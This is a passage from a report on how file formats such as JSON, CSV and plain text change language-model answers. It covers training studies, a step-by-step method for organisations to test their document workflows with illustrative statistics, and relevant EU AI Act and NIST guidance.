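Training on several forms of the same question produced a clearer improvement. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. Training GLM4-9B on all four forms raised the share of questions it answered correctly in every form from 12.08 to 19.61 percent. The gain came from the variety of forms, since extra training on multiple-choice questions alone left the share at 12.09 percent.

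Part of this gain comes from higher accuracy in each form, but consistency also improved. Among the questions GLM4-9B answered correctly in the hardest form, fill-in-the-blank, the share it also got right in the other three forms rose from 49 to 60 percent. The larger GLM4-32B got 25.99 percent of all questions right in every form without this training, more than the smaller model did with it. Training raised that figure to 31.11 percent.

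Two studies used training to reduce the effect of formatting on tasks that involve tables. *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning* (2025) trained models to label table columns. Training on several prompt templates significantly narrowed the performance gap between templates, while training on one did not remove it. *Improving Robustness of Tabular Retrieval via Representational Stability* (2026) added a small trained component to models that search for tables. With tables in HTML, the component raised the share of questions for which one search model ranked the right table first from 9 to 18 percent. The benefit carried over only partly to other datasets.

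Users who can't train a model can mix layouts in the prompt instead. In *Towards LLMs Robustness to Changes in Prompt Format Styles*, Ngweta, Kate and colleagues (2025) gave each worked example a different layout and asked the model to rewrite each example in another. On one task, this reduced the spread in Llama-3-70B's accuracy across layouts from 21.5 to 6.4 points. On another, accuracy rose from 14–23 percent to 71–80 percent, but the spread hardly changed. Ordinary prompts gave a smaller spread on some of the 16 datasets.

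None of these studies trained a general-purpose model to answer questions about the same documents in Markdown, CSV, JSON and HTML together. The closest evidence is an experiment by Varriale and colleagues, in which training on the test format recovered much of the lost accuracy. That supports matching the training format to the files a workflow will receive, but doesn't show that training on a mixture would prepare a model for a format absent from its training.

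## How to test a document system before relying on it

A hospital, bank or compliance office can find out whether its own workflow is safe to use by testing a few hundred of its own documents. Published studies aren't enough, because which format does worst, and by how much, depends on the model, the upload route and the task. For example, a bank might ask a model whether each loan application meets its written lending rules. Online applications might arrive as JSON, while branch staff upload CSV files and brokers send plain text.

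### Three tests for three kinds of fault

Staff can test the converter alone, without a language model, by converting a file and checking that the resulting text keeps everything that matters in the original. For colours and highlights, they can compare the text with the Word file's own formatting records, which Zhao and colleagues used as their answer key. They can also build a trial document with a different code word in each of these places: the header, a footnote, a comment, a merged cell and a tracked change. Any code word missing from the output shows where the converter loses text.

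Converters can also add formatting that isn't in the original document. At one point, Zhao and colleagues' converter marked ordinary black text in table cells as coloured, which gave the model false cues.

Staff test the model on fixed text by pasting the same record into the prompt as JSON, CSV and plain text. Comparing the three results helps locate a fault. To test the whole workflow, staff send files by the route employees normally use, with the same settings and tools.

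| Converter alone | Model on fixed text | Whole workflow | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Fails | The converter loses content |
| Passes | Fails | Fails | The model reads one format poorly |
| Passes | Passes | Fails | The upload route interferes, for example through a row limit or a code tool |
| Fails | Passes | Passes | The converter loses content that the test questions didn't need |

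In the last case the system may still be unsafe, because a later question may need the missing content. Customers of a hosted service often can't see the text its converter produces. They can still upload the trial document and ask for the code words, but a wrong answer could come from either the converter or the model.

### Choosing documents and making the versions

Staff should first list the file types people have sent in recent months, then draw a random sample of real documents. A test should reflect real conditions of use as far as is practical, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union issued by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

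A random sample can miss unusual documents. In the collection that Zhao and colleagues scanned, 2.6 percent of policy documents had red or highlighted text only outside the main body, such as in a header or footnote. A random sample of 30 would have about a 45 percent chance of containing none of these. Staff can add such documents to the sample, but they should report those results separately so that rare cases don't distort the overall rate.

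For each application, staff enter the fields into one master record and generate the JSON, CSV and text versions directly from it, as Zhang and colleagues did with their test files. If staff instead converted the JSON to CSV and then the CSV to text, an error in the first conversion could affect both the CSV and text versions.

A program then reads each version back and compares it with the master record. It checks every value with its field name and unit, and whether a blank means "none" or "unknown". If the program reads the branch code 00127 in a CSV file as the number 127, as some software does, the comparison fails even though the file is correct. Staff should note such failures, because the workflow's own software may make the same mistake.

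Reading a file back can also hide an error. If the program that writes the file omits the currency and the program that reads it assumes euros, the comparison passes. Reading the files with different software makes this less likely, but a person should still compare some versions by eye. Programs can't easily read free prose back reliably, so two people should check its fields against the master record.

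Golsefid checked only that every word and number had stayed in place. That is enough when the only change is from commas to vertical bars, but it would not detect a merged heading that no longer covers the right columns.

Staff should repair any test version that fails these checks. They should not remove a real file from the workflow test just because it converts badly, since the bank will receive more files like it.

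### Running the versions and scoring the answers

Each version needs at least three runs. If a model's answer to a yes-or-no question is effectively a coin toss, three runs will all give the same answer a quarter of the time, and five runs about 6 percent of the time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a study that used five runs per task. If answers rarely change between runs, testing more documents is usually a better use of the budget than adding runs.

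Two employees should work out the right answers from the original files. The Princeton researchers found that grading errors in one benchmark distorted measures of reliability more than they distorted accuracy.

The sample should also include some questions that the document cannot answer, such as a question about the applicant's income when the application doesn't state it. In Golsefid's tests, models reliably identified when essential information was missing, but often calculated an answer when the question had an impossible premise. A bank could test for this second problem by asking about a loan whose end date is before its start date.

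Scoring should ignore harmless differences in wording but still catch real errors. Golsefid accepted any number within 0.1 percent of the right answer. That is reasonable for school mathematics, but it would allow a €900 error on a €1 million loan. The bank should therefore set a separate tolerance for each field.

Loose text matching causes similar problems. Looser rules would have accepted 4.8 percent of the pairs that Zhao and colleagues' four-word match rejected, but most of these were different requirements that shared stock phrases. If a program or another model scores the answers, the International Network recommends checking those scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

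The bank should also record the evidence that the model cites. Zhang and colleagues took their threshold for counting evidence as similar from earlier work, and two experts checked it against three other settings on 20 samples. More simply, the bank can ask the model to name the field that decided the case and count how often that field changes.

### A worked example with 300 applications

The bank runs 300 applications three times in each of three formats, for 2,700 runs in total. An application is *unstable* in a format if its three runs disagree. A *stable flip* is an application that gets one decision in all three JSON runs and the opposite decision in all three runs of another format. The results below are invented.

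| Format | Right answers (%) | Unstable applications | Stable flips from JSON | Deciding field changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 94.0 | 9 | – | – |
| Plain text | 93.7 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| CSV | 90.7 | 18 | 15 | 24 |

To find the share of flips above the rerun baseline, the bank compares every JSON run with every CSV run of the same application, which makes nine comparisons per application. For a stable flip, all nine disagree. If each unstable application is unstable in only one format, and two of its three runs in that format match the other format's answer, then three of its nine comparisons disagree.

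```
CSV against JSON:     (15 × 9 + 9 × 3 + 18 × 3) / 2,700 = 8.0%
JSON rerun baseline:  9 × 2 / 900 = 2.0%
CSV rerun baseline:   18 × 2 / 900 = 4.0%
Excess:               8.0 − (2.0 + 4.0) / 2 = 5.0 points
```

The excess of 5 points corresponds to the 15 stable flips in 300 applications. For plain text, the same calculation gives 0.3 points.

Chance is a poor explanation for the 15 flips. An application whose answer was a coin toss in both formats would show a stable flip only 1 time in 32, so it would take about 480 such applications to produce 15. The bank tested only 300, and most of those got the same answer every time.

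Suppose 11 of the 15 flips went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.12, which doesn't establish that CSV is less accurate. The flips still show that about one applicant in 20 would get a different decision because of the file type.

Checking the cited evidence also identifies more cases to review. If 14 of the 24 applications with a new deciding field also had a new decision, the other 10 kept the same decision for a different stated reason. Staff should read those 10 because the bank may not be able to defend that reason.

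A bank that compares many formats will find some differences by chance. Zhang and colleagues first used Cochran's Q test, which checks several formats at once. They then compared pairs of formats with a Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. The worst format may also have scored lowest partly by chance, so the bank should confirm the result on new documents before banning a file type.

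### What 30 or 300 documents can establish

If the true rate of stable flips is r, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen documents is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a test with no flips:

```
r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

n = 300 gives 1.0%
n = 30 gives 9.5%
```

If a test finds no flips, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the flip rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of documents. The bank can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent after testing 300 documents without a flip, but after only 30 the rate could still be almost 10 percent. The next table gives the chance that a test finds at least one flip.

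| True flip rate (%) | 30 documents (%) | 300 documents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 26 |
| 1 | 26 | 95 |
| 5 | 79 | over 99 |
| 10 | 96 | over 99 |

Thirty documents are enough to reveal a severe fault but not to measure its rate precisely. In the OpenAI workflow that Zhang and colleagues tested on Construct, CSV changed about 30 percent of decisions, so a test of 30 records would almost certainly have revealed some of these changes. If the decision changes for 3 of 30 documents, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate runs from about 2 to 27 percent. If it changes for 30 of 300, the interval runs from about 7 to 14 percent.

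To show with 95 percent confidence that the flip rate is below 1 percent, the bank needs 299 documents with no flips, 473 with one, or 628 with two. The plain-text test had one flip in 300 documents, so the true rate could be as high as about 1.6 percent.

These calculations assume the documents are independent. If 300 applications come from only ten broker templates, and the template determines whether an answer flips, the effective sample size is closer to ten than to 300.

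### Setting an acceptable rate

The acceptable rate depends on how many harmful errors the organisation can tolerate and how many a reviewer would catch:

```
acceptable rate = tolerable errors per year / (documents per year × share of errors missed)
```

Suppose the bank receives 20,000 CSV applications a year and will tolerate at most 20 wrong decisions caused by the format. Without review, the limit on the format's error rate is 0.1 percent. If reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors, the limit rises to 0.5 percent. The bank would need about 3,000 test documents with no flips to demonstrate the first limit, and about 600 to demonstrate the second.

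In the worked example, CSV turned 11 of 300 answers from right to wrong (3.7 percent). At that rate, CSV would cause about 730 wrong decisions a year without review and 150 with it, so it fails the test either way. The bank could convert CSV files to JSON before the model receives them, then repeat the test. If it also wants to treat identical applicants alike, it should set a limit on all flips, including those that correct an error.

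The bank should place some known errors in the reviewers' queue and measure how many they catch. The Princeton researchers argue that a system with 90 percent accuracy may be suitable when a person checks its work, but inadequate when it acts alone.

The acceptable error rate depends on the question. A hospital might accept occasional errors in ward names but almost none in doses. A single relative threshold is too crude for setting these limits. Golsefid counts a model as collapsed when its accuracy falls below 80 percent of its own baseline. This is useful for comparing models, but a hospital system that starts at 98 percent accuracy could fall to 79 percent and still pass.

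### When to test again and what to log

A test result applies only to the workflow that produced it. The organisation should repeat the full test after changing the model, converter, prompt or document template, and when people start sending a new file type. Even a small repair can change the result. Zhao and colleagues' converter at first treated only yellow highlighting as a warning. When they included other colours, the share of marked paragraphs that received a label rose from 79.1 to 97.6 percent.

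The same researchers repeated their main comparison after fixing the false colour marks in table cells. The estimated benefit of labels barely changed, from 0.084 to 0.085, but the p-value rose from 0.005 to 0.049. Without the second run, they would have reported much stronger evidence than they found with the repaired converter.

Providers can change a hosted service without the customer doing anything. Running the same 30 documents every week is an inexpensive way to detect large changes. It won't reliably detect small ones, so the organisation should also run the full test at regular intervals.

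In daily use, the log should contain enough detail for staff to reconstruct a disputed answer.

| Item to log | What it helps staff find out |
|---|---|
| File type and a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents | Whether two uploads were identical |
| Versions of the converter, prompt and model | What changed between two answers |
| Text or images that reached the model, where the service exposes them | Whether content was missing |
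| Rows cut, searches made and code run | Whether the upload route caused the error |
| Answer, cited evidence and any correction by a reviewer | How often each format leads to errors |

The log will contain patient or customer data, so it needs the same protection as the original files.

A good way to test whether format affects the answers is to convert a small random sample of live applications from CSV to JSON or the reverse, run them again without affecting the real decisions, and compare the answers. Comparing approval rates between CSV and JSON applications is not a good test, because branch customers may differ from online customers.

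### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must design these systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and how the developer measured it. The systems must also be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that may occur in the system or its environment.

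The article requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it sets no minimum accuracy or test method itself. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions.

After the 2026 amendment, the dates depend on why a system is high-risk. The unofficial copy of *Article 15* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III, which lists uses such as assessing a person's creditworthiness. It gives 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which lists EU product laws such as those on medical devices.

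Article 15 does not mention document format. One could infer that a system that gives different decisions on equivalent files does not perform consistently, or is not resilient to inconsistencies in its environment. The second reading is less certain because a valid CSV file is not an error or a fault. One could also infer that developers should specify which formats their stated accuracy applies to. A bank can reasonably ask for this information even if the law does not clearly require it.

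The article's duties cover the design and development of systems, which are mainly the supplier's responsibility. *Article 15*, an interpretation by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, goes beyond the law's wording by also applying them to organisations that use the systems. It lists documented error rates and recorded tests under difficult or imperfect conditions as ways to show compliance. A format test could be one of those records, though this also goes beyond the law's wording.

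### What NIST guidance says about varying inputs

The most relevant NIST document is AI 800-2, a draft on automated tests of language models. NIST announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The guidance is voluntary, and its intended readers include organisations that use AI systems. The International Network still cited the initial draft in July.

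The Princeton comment quotes the draft's warning that an analysis may not account for "prompt format or task environmental conditions", and that changes in these can introduce random or systematic variation. It also cites the draft's sections on sensitivity to prompts, the number of runs per question and worst-case behaviour. These passages concern prompt format, so applying them to uploaded documents is an inference, though a small one.

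The Princeton researchers ask for tests with altered data formats and reordered fields, which are much closer to a document test. They also want NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement, while its draft treats the number of runs mainly as a tradeoff between cost and certainty. The NIST guidance does not include these proposals.

Two other publications, both from NIST, cover test design more generally. In AI 800-3, NIST analysed the scores of 22 language models on three benchmarks, using statistical models that separate the sources of variation and estimate each question's difficulty. This kind of analysis could help an organisation distinguish hard documents from unreliable formats. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a draft four-stage method for building a test around an organisation's own goals. Such a test could include a format comparison,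 although NIST's summary does not mention one.
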